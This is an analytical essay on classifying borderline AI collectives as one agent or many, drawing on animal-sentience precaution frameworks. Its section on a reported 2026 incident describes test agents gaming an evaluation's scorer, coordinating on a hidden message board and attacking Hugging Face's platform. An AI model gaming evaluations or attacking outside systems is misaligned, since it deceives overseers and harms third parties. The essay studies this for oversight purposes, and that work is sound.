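# Precautionary frameworks from animal sentience research and the classification of borderline AI collectives

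## What is a borderline AI collective?

A borderline AI collective is a group of interacting AI systems that informed people can reasonably classify either as a single agent or as a collection of separate ones. Developers now run thousands of AI systems at a time, and these systems can divide up work, share findings and act on each other's requests. Some groups are clearly collections of separate agents. Others might come to resemble a company or an army, with aims that survive the departure of any member. For borderline collectives, the evidence supports both descriptions, but people still have to decide what to monitor, what to shut down and who should be held responsible for any damage.

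Animal welfare policy has faced a similar problem. Nobody can prove that crabs feel pain, but people who catch, farm and cook them still have to decide how to treat them, so researchers and regulators have developed methods for choosing precautions while the question remains open. Those methods might help with AI collectives too. The idea is new, since research on animal sentience and research on group agency have developed separately. An obvious weakness is that welfare rules exist for the sake of the animal, while rules about AI collectives exist mostly to keep people safe and to settle who is accountable.

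### Sentience, agents and groups

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Agency is a different property. Engineers use "AI agent" loosely, for a language model that can use tools and take many steps towards a task without a person directing each one. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List describes an intentional agent as an entity that meets at least three conditions. It has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs"). It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "goals"). And it can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to the kitchen. A system could meet all three conditions without feeling anything. List readily calls some machines agents, but he regards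 conscious AI as very hypothetical.

A group agent is an organised collective that has its own goals and representations and acts on them. List, building on earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, counts firms, courts, universities and states as examples. An aggregate is a set of interacting members with no group-level goals or representations, such as the pedestrians on a street at a given moment. List also does not count striking workers, or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, as group agents. Group agency involves cooperation but requires more than that, so although these people may coordinate closely and share intentions, only the individuals are agents.

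List believes in group agents because economists and political scientists cannot make good sense of what firms and states do without ascribing aims to them. List argues that if we need a property to explain how something behaves, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. Other philosophers think successful explanation is all that agency amounts to, rather than evidence of it. A sceptic will reply that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is just shorthand for what its managers intend. The sceptic will be right about some groups, because a full description of their members leaves nothing about the group unexplained. A collective is borderline when informed people can reasonably disagree about whether a full description of its members leaves anything about the group unexplained.

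### When the group's view is not its members' view

A group can believe something that its members do not. Suppose a panel of three people must vote on whether a firm is liable for an accident. The firm is liable only if it had a duty to the victim (P) and failed in that duty (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Member 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
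| Member 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each member is consistent, but most members accept P, most accept Q, and most reject the claim that both hold. A panel that decides every proposition by majority vote will therefore sometimes contradict itself, however careful its members are.

To stay consistent, the panel needs a procedure other than majority voting on every question. It could vote on P and Q and then draw the logical conclusion. It would then find the firm liable, although two of its three members think otherwise. Or it could vote only on liability and clear the firm. To give a consistent reason, it would then have to reject P or Q, even though a majority accepts each. If liability depends on three conditions and each member rejects a different one, every condition passes by two votes to one. A panel that reasons from the conditions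 then finds the firm liable when all three members would have cleared it.

List and Pettit draw on formal results that generalise the point. The members' opinions, taken together with the procedure that combines them, may still determine what the group thinks, but the group's view on a given proposition does not generally depend only on the members' views on that proposition. An investigator who questioned each member separately could therefore learn everyone's opinion and still get the group's wrong. Having a rule for combining votes does not make a group an agent, because it also needs goals and the means to pursue them.

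### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an AI agent must exploit a particular software weakness and bring back a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work alone, but roughly 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company did not pay them for the assessment.

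The incident began with tasks that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. One agent stuck on such a task posted a request for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag without doing the task. They had also read the published paper on the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. (Words like "believe" and "conclude" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their reasoning and then acted on.) So they looked for a general way to fool the scorer, and some of them thought that data on Hugging Face might hold clues to how it worked. Wijk and colleagues therefore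 interpret the attack as mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, and only secondarily an attempt to steal answers. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and none of this raised the agents' score.

OpenAI's emphasis is slightly different, naming the search for solutions online as a primary driver. The evidence is compatible with both explanations. When Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The system classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and as seeking solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

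Press coverage since October has offered another interpretation but no new measurements. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article of 16 October, describes the attack as an effort to hide cheating. This partly fits METR's account, in which agents aimed to hide their cheating from the scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to hide it from people. As late as 5 November, Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) still relied on METR's counts and repeated its caveats.

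The attack weakened early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside them ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests a week later.

### One agent or many?

A good deal of evidence supports calling the 1,200 agents a single agent. Together, the agents on the board pursued a project far bigger than any one task, which was to fool the scorer in general. They also divided the labour. A chief coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found 9 whose work descended from its orders. The project also outlasted its members. When the board's founder was running short of its allotted budget, it handed its notes to a newcomer with more budget, which became the chief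 coordinator. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help what they called the "collective". Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% quickly joined in. The investigators think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

The agents had the beginnings of a decision procedure. They posted "hold" and "veto" notices to stop one another from interfering with shared work. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. A single agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the proposer gave up the plan without anyone counting votes. Another agent wanted to replace a missing shared file that belonged to an absent colleague. It looked up what the others had done in a similar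 case, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody vetoed. The colleague later thanked it.

But the procedure often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and took their silence for agreement. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work. Agents could not tell from the names on the board who was writing. After a case of mistaken identity, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one recipient trusted the signatures without checking them. The chief coordinator of the earlier work did not lead the attack and seems to have lost interest in it. OpenAI wrote that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence", and some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

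Those refusals are weaker evidence against a group agent than they seem. On List's account, a group agent can contain deep disagreement, just as a company can, as long as we still need to refer to the group to explain what happened. The stronger argument for counting the agents as many is that we may not need to. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, about 95% by the investigators' estimate, and most of those on the board faced the same kind of hopeless task. Similar systems in similar trouble will tend to pursue the same goal, and each agent stood to gain if the scorer was fooled. The incentives also fit this reading. According to Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin whose work Financiarul describes, an agent that could not solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or the test caught it cheating, so trying to cheat carried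 no extra penalty.

Even the sacrifices look less like devotion to a group on closer inspection. Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational". The agent that first proposed one type of self-risking experiment dropped its own minutes before submitting its answer, because the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Other agents helped with nothing to gain, and said so in their reasoning. But a wish to help one's peers is still an individual motive, as it is for List's villagers.

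Of List's three conditions, the collective does best on the capacity to act. It does fairly well on representation, since shared notes, including one important error, guided hundreds of agents for days. Motivation is doubtful because it is hard to find a goal that belonged to the board and that its members did not already hold individually. The investigators also used AI agents to read much of the material, which ran to over a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that these readers may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. The case is borderline because an informed person could decide either way.

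### What hangs on the classification

How overseers classify such systems affects what they look at. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an alert on 27 June that led its staff to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, other responders closed the security holes they had found and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board. The leaders of the response did not realise that the board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

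That is a mistake even if one doesn't believe in group agents, since messages matter in a crowd too. But the two classifications suggest different questions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how prone a model is to compromise infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. If the collective was an aggregate, an overseer mostly needs facts like this about single models. If it was a group agent, the overseer also needs to know how the group reaches decisions, where it keeps what it has learned, and whether it would continue after losing half its members. The vote among three people shows why tests on single members might not reveal this.

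The question will probably arise in more than one incident. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to systems that outperform whole human organisations.

Responsibility also depends on the classification. List gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the law never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm, a shortfall philosophers call a responsibility gap. List's remedy is to hold the company itself responsible, alongside any individuals who carried out, authorised or designed what it did. In the Hugging Face case, people at OpenAI had designed and authorised the tests, but no human directed the attack. If the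 agents were an aggregate, there is no group to share the blame, which leaves the company and its staff. If they were a group agent, List's reasoning at least raises the possibility of blaming the collective as well. That conclusion would help a developer more than the victims, because a swarm of test runs has no assets to seize or licence to revoke.

Classifying a borderline AI collective resembles judging whether a crab is sentient. Observers cannot see group agency or sentience directly, so they infer each from behaviour and internal organisation, and they disagree about which signs (or "markers") deserve weight. A regulator who wrongly assumes that crabs feel nothing permits a great deal of suffering, while one who wrongly assumes that they are sentient imposes costs on fishing for no benefit. Similarly, an overseer who mistakes a group agent for a crowd may stop a few members and miss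 the plan, while one who mistakes a crowd for a group agent may shut down harmless work or excuse the people who set it up. Postponing the decision does not avoid the choice, because crabs are still being cooked in the meantime. On 11 July, hundreds of agents turned to the attack on Hugging Face within hours, and anyone trying to stop them that day would have had to act without knowing whether they faced one opponent or 700.

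## How does animal welfare policy act without proof of sentience?

Without proof of sentience, regulators still need a way to decide which animals to protect. People who argue about animal sentience often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against a serious threat. In practice, this tends to mean giving the animal the benefit of the doubt. That is hard to apply because there is some doubt about almost every creature, and it is unclear what the benefit should be.

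### Two rules for legislators

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE), tried to make the advice precise in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017). He proposed two rules. The first sets a deliberately low bar for evidence. For the purposes of legislation, there is enough evidence that a whole order of animals is sentient once sound experiments have found at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. (An order is a large biological grouping, such as the decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps.) The second is that lawmakers should aim to bring every order that meets this bar under animal protection law.

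Hermit crabs appear to weigh the risk of injury against possible gains, which many researchers regard as a sign of sentience. Under the 2017 rules, that one finding could extend legal protection to lobsters and shrimps as well. Nobody then has to test every species, but the protection of shrimps may rest entirely on experiments with crabs. The rules also leave open how much protection a covered animal should get.

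### From a review to a statute

The British government soon had to consider whether decapods and cephalopods might be sentient. It had an animal sentience bill before Parliament, and a campaign called Crustacean Compassion wanted decapods included. The law on animal experiments already covered cephalopods such as octopuses and squid. The environment department, Defra, commissioned Birch and colleagues to review the evidence, and their 2021 report covers more than 300 studies.

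The team worked more cautiously than the 2017 rules required. They assessed each group of animals against eight criteria, most of them about pain, and stated how confident they were that the group met each one. Among decapods they generalised only within an infraorder, a subdivision of the order, so results from one species of true crab counted for other true crabs but not for shrimps.

An experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook is an example of the evidence they relied on. Crook let pygmy octopuses choose between three chambers with different wall patterns, then injected some of them with acetic acid in the chamber they had liked best. The injected octopuses then avoided that chamber and came to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic. They also scraped at the skin around the injection site, and stopped when the anaesthetic took effect. If they had merely learned to link the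 wall pattern with the acid, one would expect the pattern to set off the scraping. Instead their preferences changed, which suggests that something in the animal evaluates places by what has happened there. Each group had only seven or eight animals, and no behaviour of this kind proves that an octopus feels anything.

The team had high confidence that octopuses met at least seven of the eight criteria. For the family of shrimps that includes the king prawn, the team had low or very low confidence on most criteria. Hardly anyone had looked for evidence in prawns, so low confidence did not mean that they probably feel nothing.

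The government wanted a single line in the law, but the evidence did not show where to draw it. The report said Parliament could either include all decapods or leave out the suborder that contains the king prawn. Birch and colleagues recommended including them all, because few officials would know one suborder from the other and every department had to be able to understand the law. Prawns are therefore in the statute partly because it would have been difficult to draft a clear law without them. Birch defends this as a legitimate practical reason, and it is hard to see what else he and his colleagues could have done with a yes-or-no question.

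The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* became law on 28 April 2022. It covers vertebrates other than humans, cephalopods and decapods. The legal scholar Joshua Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, calls its name misleading because the law applies to a fixed list of animals, not to all sentient ones. Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation, but both Houses of Parliament must approve the change (*Commentary on provisions of Act*). Insects are the obvious omission, and Birch says that his team would probably have considered more invertebrates if Defra had not limited the review to two groups.

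The Act has changed how ministers make policy more than how people treat crabs. It sets up an Animal Sentience Committee, which questions whether ministers have duly considered the harm that new policies might do to animals (Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law*, 2022). It places no duty on fishermen or cooks. SeafoodSource's *UK's animal welfare law not expected to have impact on shellfish* made this point early, although it was a forecast and not a finding about what restaurants later did. Two years after the Act passed, Birch was still proposing a ban on boiling animals alive without stunning them first, which the Act does not contain. Lawmakers had applied the 2017 rule about action, at least to decapods and cephalopods, without deciding what anyone should do differently.

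### The duty not to cause gratuitous suffering

Birch's later book, *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), separates those two decisions. It also covers cases beyond animals, including unresponsive patients with brain injuries, human fetuses, brain tissue grown in laboratories and AI. Its framework has three principles. The whole argument depends on the first, which is that people ought at minimum to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence.

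Suffering is gratuitous when the activity causing it has no defence, as when somebody tortures an animal for fun. It is also gratuitous when the activity is defensible, as many people think farming and medical research are, but those responsible fail to take proportionate steps to prevent the suffering.

The word "proportionate" replaces an older British formula, which said that people should minimise harm to animals "as far as is reasonably possible". Birch objects that it is always reasonably possible to stop an activity, such as farming animals or driving a car that may hit one, yet there is no general agreement that people should give up either. Steps are proportionate if they do enough about the risk, given how bad the suffering may be and how strong the reasons for the activity are. People with very different moral outlooks can accept a duty to take such steps. A Jain will derive it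 from non-violence, a follower of Kant from the duty to cultivate a good character, and a utilitarian from the badness of suffering. They will still disagree, sometimes bitterly, about how much is enough.

Birch does not let the duty depend on personal belief, because a duty that lapsed whenever someone doubted the animal's sentience would be useless. A cook who has never looked into whether crabs feel pain is negligent, and one who carries on despite knowing there is serious evidence is reckless. If the crab does suffer, the suffering is gratuitous in both cases, even though neither cook meant any harm.

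Birch's conclusion follows from a duty people already acknowledge, plus the fact that they do not know which beings it covers. He is explicit that his reasoning does not start from a general precautionary principle, so someone could reject precaution in climate policy and public health and still accept his conclusion. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that there is a family of precautionary principles rather than a single one, united by the norm that scientific uncertainty must never paralyse policy. Birch does accept this norm for sentience, where he thinks it is clearly right, whatever its merits elsewhere, because conclusive evidence is unlikely to arrive soon.

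The vocabulary of animal welfare precaution applies to AI collectives more easily than the argument does, because the duty not to cause suffering gives no reason to look for group agents that feel nothing. An argument with the same structure would need to start from another widely shared duty, most naturally the duty not to endanger other people through recklessness or negligence.

### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

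To apply the duty under uncertainty, Birch needs a test for when doubt becomes serious enough to matter. He calls a system a sentience candidate if there is a body of evidence that

- makes sentience a realistic possibility, which it would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions affecting the system, and
- is rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and to design and assess precautions.

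A "realistic possibility" of sentience requires positive evidence. Birch argues that being unable to rule sentience out is not enough, because our theories are so immature that this test would exclude nothing. The system need not be probably sentient, but the possibility must follow from a theory that has earned serious attention. A few philosophers hold that all living things feel, and a brain-dead patient may still have a working spinal cord, but courts do not stop surgeons from taking such a patient's organs on that account. Birch thinks the courts are right, and that this shows how much people on opposite sides of the scientific debate already agree about which views to set aside.

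Birch concedes that the word "irresponsible" involves a value judgement. Scientists can report what the experiments found, but whether it would be wrong to ignore the findings is partly a moral question, so two people who agree on every experiment could still disagree about whether an animal is a sentience candidate.

Birch classes an animal as a sentience candidate only if the evidence is rich enough to inform precautions, which excludes the king prawn. There is some evidence of sentience in its relatives, but so little about the prawn itself that any precaution would be a guess. Birch declines to relax the definition to give such animals the benefit of the doubt, because the category is meant to start a discussion of precautions that evidence can inform. Where there is too little evidence for that, he wants people to gather more of it urgently.

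He puts such cases in a separate category, investigation priorities. An investigation priority falls short of candidacy, but further research could plausibly show it to be a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one. The last condition excludes systems whose sentience has no bearing on policy, such as a deep-sea worm that nobody disturbs, even if they are scientifically interesting.

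| Birch's classification | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sentience candidate | All adult vertebrates; octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; crabs, lobsters and crayfish; adult insects; human fetuses from the start of the second trimester |
| Investigation priority | King prawns and their close relatives; insect larvae; spiders; snails and slugs; nematode worms; large language models |
| Neither | Patients whose brains have died; isolated spinal cords; single-celled organisms |

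Under Birch's second framework principle, if a system is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that put it at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. The principle does not always require precautions. Birch imagines that scientists find evidence of sentience in dust mites, and allows that we might consider the matter properly and conclude that there is nothing proportionate to be done. The principle forbids failing to consider the matter or leaving it unresolved indefinitely.

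According to the third principle, people should judge proportionality through informed, inclusive and democratic processes, and revisit their decisions periodically and whenever important new evidence appears. Experts decide whether a system is a candidate. A panel of ordinary citizens then uses Birch's four tests to decide what to do about it, because that choice involves weighing values against each other, and scientists have no special authority to do that.

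Under the 2017 rules, one indicator in one species was enough to bring a whole order under the law. Candidacy now leads to a debate, which may end in a ban, a code of practice or no action. In his *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch describes the change as pragmatic. Decision makers, he argues, should stop asking "Is it sentient?" and ask whether it is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, because they can answer that question with the evidence they have.

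Birch does not apply these categories to groups, but they can be adapted. An agency candidate would be a collective with enough evidence of possible group agency that ignoring that possibility in oversight decisions would be irresponsible. The richness of the evidence would matter here too. An overseer might suspect that a swarm is acting as one agent but know nothing about how it works inside. Much like a regulator trying to protect prawns, that overseer would have a reason to investigate but very little to base a precaution on.

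### A probability or a standard of evidence?

Some philosophers prefer a numerical threshold. According to *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026), Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that a probability of sentience of around 1 in 1,000 is enough to warrant moral consideration when the potential harm is severe. This approach is attractive because it treats sentience like any other risk, and people routinely guard against disasters far less likely than that. The calculation can also include the number of beings at stake. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sentient and a million copies of it are running, the expected number of sentient copies is 1,000, although the real number is presumably either a million or none.

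A probability threshold for protecting animals is hard to apply because people disagree about the probabilities. Someone convinced that feeling requires a mammal's brain might put the chance that a crab is sentient well below 1 in 1,000 and see no need to protect it, while someone drawn to the idea that all life is sentient might put even yeast above the threshold. Birch points out that there are no agreed degrees of belief about these cases. His standard gives both people the same verdict because it depends on the published evidence and on which theories merit serious consideration.

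Birch leaves the term "realistic possibility" vague. British officials use a scale on which it means a probability of at least 40%. Birch rejects that as far too high but does not say how low the probability can be.

Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks there is too much uncertainty about AI for this approach to work. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), he argues that any estimate of the chance that an AI is conscious will have a large margin of error, since researchers disagree about what counts as a marker of consciousness, how much weight each marker deserves, and whether markers derived from animals apply to machines at all. If that margin straddles the threshold for taking precautions, nobody can say with confidence whether precautions are due. McClelland doubts that better science will help, because he thinks consciousness is deeply resistant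 to scientific inquiry. He reads Birch's phrase "irresponsible to ignore" as a threshold without a number, so he thinks the objection applies to Birch as well.

The objection is strong against a threshold like 1 in 1,000. One expert could put the chance that a large language model is sentient at one in ten and another at one in a million, and no experiment available today would show who was nearer the truth. Birch's standard holds up better because applying it doesn't require estimating a probability. It also has a category for hard cases, called investigation priorities, which calls for further research. Birch puts large language models in this category because he thinks researchers cannot yet see enough of their inner workings to judge them.

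This only partly avoids the objection, because somebody still has to decide which theories of sentience apply to machines, and people who disagree about that will disagree about which systems are candidates. The objection is somewhat weaker for AI collectives, since McClelland attributes the difficulty to consciousness, and a group could be an agent without being conscious.

McClelland proposes asking the easier question of whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can rule out colour experience in them without settling whether they are conscious. Researchers could likewise rule out good or bad experiences in an AI that lacks the relevant states. McClelland recommends that developers avoid building AI that has such states, but admits that this could require sacrifices if advanced AI turns out to need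 them.

Mikeda keeps the precautionary approach and tries to specify the obligations that follow from each level of evidence. The framework rates a system on five dimensions: consciousness, the capacity for good and bad feelings, awareness of its own thinking, a sense of its own history, and agency. Obligations increase with the evidence, from documenting design choices to seeking something like consent before altering the system. Replika, a companion chatbot, reaches only the lowest threshold, on one or two dimensions, so its developer would have to document the relevant design decisions and be open with users about the nature of its emotional responses. Mikeda treats each running copy of a system as a separate subject, but says copies that share information might form a larger whole, and leaves open how to tell whether they do.

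## Which accounts of group agency should be taken seriously?

An overseer who suspects that a collective is acting as one agent needs some idea of what would make it one. Philosophers have proposed several incompatible accounts of group agency, and a swarm of language models counts as an agent under some but not others. Accepting every account would make almost any group of interacting systems a possible agent, while accepting only one would mean taking sides in a dispute that shows no sign of ending. Birch faced the same choice with theories of sentience. He accepted a wide range of views as part of the debate but used a narrower range to guide policy.

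### Birch's zone of reasonable disagreement

Birch's "zone of reasonable disagreement" is the range of views that a fair policy process must take seriously. It contains the positions that a reasonable person could hold after consulting all the current evidence. Such a person responds to evidence, wants to reach agreement with opponents, is not reckless about risk and does not have abhorrent values.

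Birch uses three imaginary people to show which views we need not take seriously. The first tells you to soak your hands in orange juice before using antibacterial soap, to spare the bacteria pain, and has simply made this up. The second insists that Descartes was right to place consciousness in the pineal gland and ignores evidence by refusing to read anything published since. The third wants to maximise animal suffering, a value that no policy process needs to accommodate. We can dismiss all three without a proven theory of sentience.

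The zone is wide within these limits. It includes the view that conscious experience has no physical effects, so that an animal's behaviour could never show whether it feels anything. Birch thinks this is very unlikely, but he includes it as long as its supporters are not dogmatic. He also includes biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient, even single cells.

The range that guides policy is smaller. Birch borrows the idea of a meta-consensus from political theory. People have a meta-consensus when they disagree about the best option but agree about which options are reasonable and how they relate. (List, the theorist of group agency, has written about a similar idea.) Birch thinks scientists who study sentience have a meta-consensus on five positions, which he labels R1 to R5.

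| Position | What sentience requires | Which animals could be sentient |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Brain mechanisms that only primates have | Primates |
| R2 | Mechanisms particular to the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain | Mammals |
| R3 | The neocortex in mammals, or other brain structures that do a similar job | Mammals, birds and perhaps some invertebrates |
| R4 | Mechanisms beneath the cortex, centred on the midbrain | Vertebrates |
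| R5 | The same midbrain mechanisms, or other brain structures that do a similar job | Vertebrates and some invertebrates, such as insects |

Birch orders these positions from the least to the most inclusive. The order is imperfect, since an octopus might qualify under R3 but could not under R4, but it shows roughly where a new theory would fit. Each position has some evidence behind it, but evidence also rules out some views. Sentience cannot depend on language, because people who lose their language after a brain injury and later recover it can often describe what they experienced while they were without it. It does not depend on having many neurons either. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, against 16 billion in the cortex, yet people born without a cerebellum can develop normally apart from problems with movement.

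Biopsychism is not one of the five positions, R1 to R5. Living cells approach some things and avoid others, but that does not show that anything feels good or bad to them. Birch calls biopsychism a reasonable but highly speculative hypothesis. Its supporters can defend it in academic debate and hope for better evidence, while accepting that only R1 to R5 should inform practical decisions for now.

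### Can the zone be neutral and still useful?

In *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), the philosopher Farhan Lakhany points out that Birch's tests exclude plants and single-celled organisms by requiring evidence that a biopsychist considers irrelevant. He argues that if Birch keeps the broad standard, the framework stays neutral but gives no guidance, because every living thing becomes a sentience candidate. If Birch insists on scientific evidence, the framework gives guidance but makes the kind of theoretical commitment it was supposed to avoid.

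Birch's wording makes this hard to dismiss. He describes the zone as a set of reasonable bases for action and says it would be unfair to call a proposal that follows from one of them baseless without further argument. Biopsychism is in the zone. A biopsychist might well share the concern for bacteria behind the orange juice proposal, if not the remedy, yet Birch rejects the proposal for lack of evidence.

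I think the best defence of Birch's framework concedes that it is not fully neutral. It is neutral among R1 to R5 in the way that a court is neutral between two parties. The court still applies rules of evidence, and a party who rejects those rules will lose. Biopsychists who accept ordinary scientific standards can live with the result. The framework overrules those who think studies of brains are irrelevant, and it would be more honest to tell them so.

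*Animal Sentience*, which published Lakhany's objection, lists 21 commentaries on Birch's book and no response from him. In an earlier exchange with other critics, Birch (2025, *Sentience and the science-policy nexus*) says the book is about decisions that force us to draw a "pragmatic line" between the sentient and the non-sentient. That suggests he could accept the court's kind of neutrality, because a line that people draw in order to act does not have to fit everyone's metaphysics.

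The framework would be in more trouble if scientists shared no meta-consensus. Birch infers one by placing the published theories on his scale, not by asking the theorists whether they agree. Another commentary on the book, by Daniel West, is titled *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus* (2026), and Birch has not replied to it in the journal either. His definition of a sentience candidate could still work without a meta-consensus. It requires evidence that would be irresponsible to ignore, and a regulator could judge each theory by that standard without general agreement. But two regulators might then draw up different lists of serious theories and protect different animals, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

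A wide zone may also allow agreement only on weak precautions. The legal scholar John Adenitire warns in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026) that a consensus across deeply divided moral outlooks may support only minimal protection for animals, especially if it has to include philosophers who deny that animals have moral status. Some serious philosophers likewise deny that groups are ever agents. But the parallel is not exact, because someone who thinks animals don't matter has little reason to protect them, whereas someone who denies that a swarm is an agent may still be very worried about what it will do.

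### Accounts that could make a swarm an agent

Birch's tests can be applied to theories of group agency, although he does not do this himself. List's functional account, which defines group agency by goals and representations at the level of the group, passes easily and has a long history. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes the philosopher Peter French's earlier argument that a corporation's agency lies in its internal decision structure, the organisation chart and rules that turn what employees think and do into a decision of the company.

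On a functional account, the parts of a group agent can be people or programs. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that AI systems could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, either by design or through markets in which AI services trade with one another. They reason that if specialised systems turn out to be more efficient, those systems will have to coordinate, and group agency could easily emerge from this. The last step seems too quick to me, since List's villagers coordinate to provide a public good without becoming an agent. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), a paper about the message board behind the July attack, also notes that philosophers generally require much more than coordination for group agency, and does not claim that the board met all their criteria.

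Other philosophers require less for group agency. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, reports Deborah Tollefsen's argument that organisations are agents because we succeed in explaining what they do by referring to their beliefs, intentions and desires. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) asks when it makes sense to view a group of agents as a single agent, partly because simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has.

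If agency is whatever best predicts behaviour, whether a collective is one agent may depend on who is predicting. Hugging Face's security staff could see the attack but not the reasoning behind it, so they might have done best to assume a single determined intruder. An investigator with every transcript might predict more by following particular agents. The same collective would then be one agent to its victims and many to its developer. Lewis-Martin would object that whether something is an agent does not depend on its observers. An agent would be like a dog, which is a dog whether or not anyone regards it as one, and unlike a workspace, which exists only because somebody uses the objects on a desk together.

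Despite this objection, the predictive account belongs in the zone if it is restricted. We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be warm, or a crowd of commuters as wanting to get to work, and formal models of agency can be applied just as broadly. An account that counts all these as agents would be like biopsychism about sentience. People may hold it, but it gives an overseer no reason to look at one collective before another. A sensible restriction is that treating the group as an agent must predict something that a simple description of its members misses.

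### Accounts on which it could not

Manuel Velasquez, whose work Fourie summarises, denies that corporations literally have intentions. He argues that actions always originate in people. A corporation carries out its members' intentions and may help to shape them, but only a person has a conscious mind that can hold an intention. In his view, groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense. This can be a description that compares a firm's behaviour to a person's, or a legal decision to treat the firm as though it had intentions.

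Velasquez was writing about groups of conscious people. Applied to AI systems, his view implies that if language models are not conscious, a single model has only as-if intentions, just as a group does. Describing the system as one agent or as 700 would then be a way of speaking, and neither description would be literally true. The only real intentions would belong to the people who built and launched the system, and none of them intended the July attack.

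This is less of an obstacle to precaution than it sounds, because an overseer can decide to treat a swarm as if it were an agent, much as the law does with firms. In July the AI agents in effect made the same decision themselves. *The Hermon Moment* argues that the structure they created on the message board became something they represented to themselves and treated as a source of reasons. They recognised offices and issued instructions in the name of a collective interest. A group with no mind of its own may still change what its members do, because they act as if it had one. Velasquez's view belongs in the zone because it is a considered position with a long history, although many philosophers deny that intentions require consciousness.

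Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who distinguishes people who do the same thing from people who share a goal. When a storm breaks and everyone runs to the same shelter, each person is looking after himself. Tomasello thinks chimpanzees hunting monkeys behave in much the same way, because each wants the catch for itself and tries to grab it afterwards. Early humans hunting an antelope had a common goal and a role for each hunter. But Spiegel sees no need for a group agent even in the antelope hunt. On her account, some rule combines individual intentions into a synchronised intention. She accuses List and Pettit of inferring that groups exist as agents from the way people talk, as when they call Russia an aggressor.

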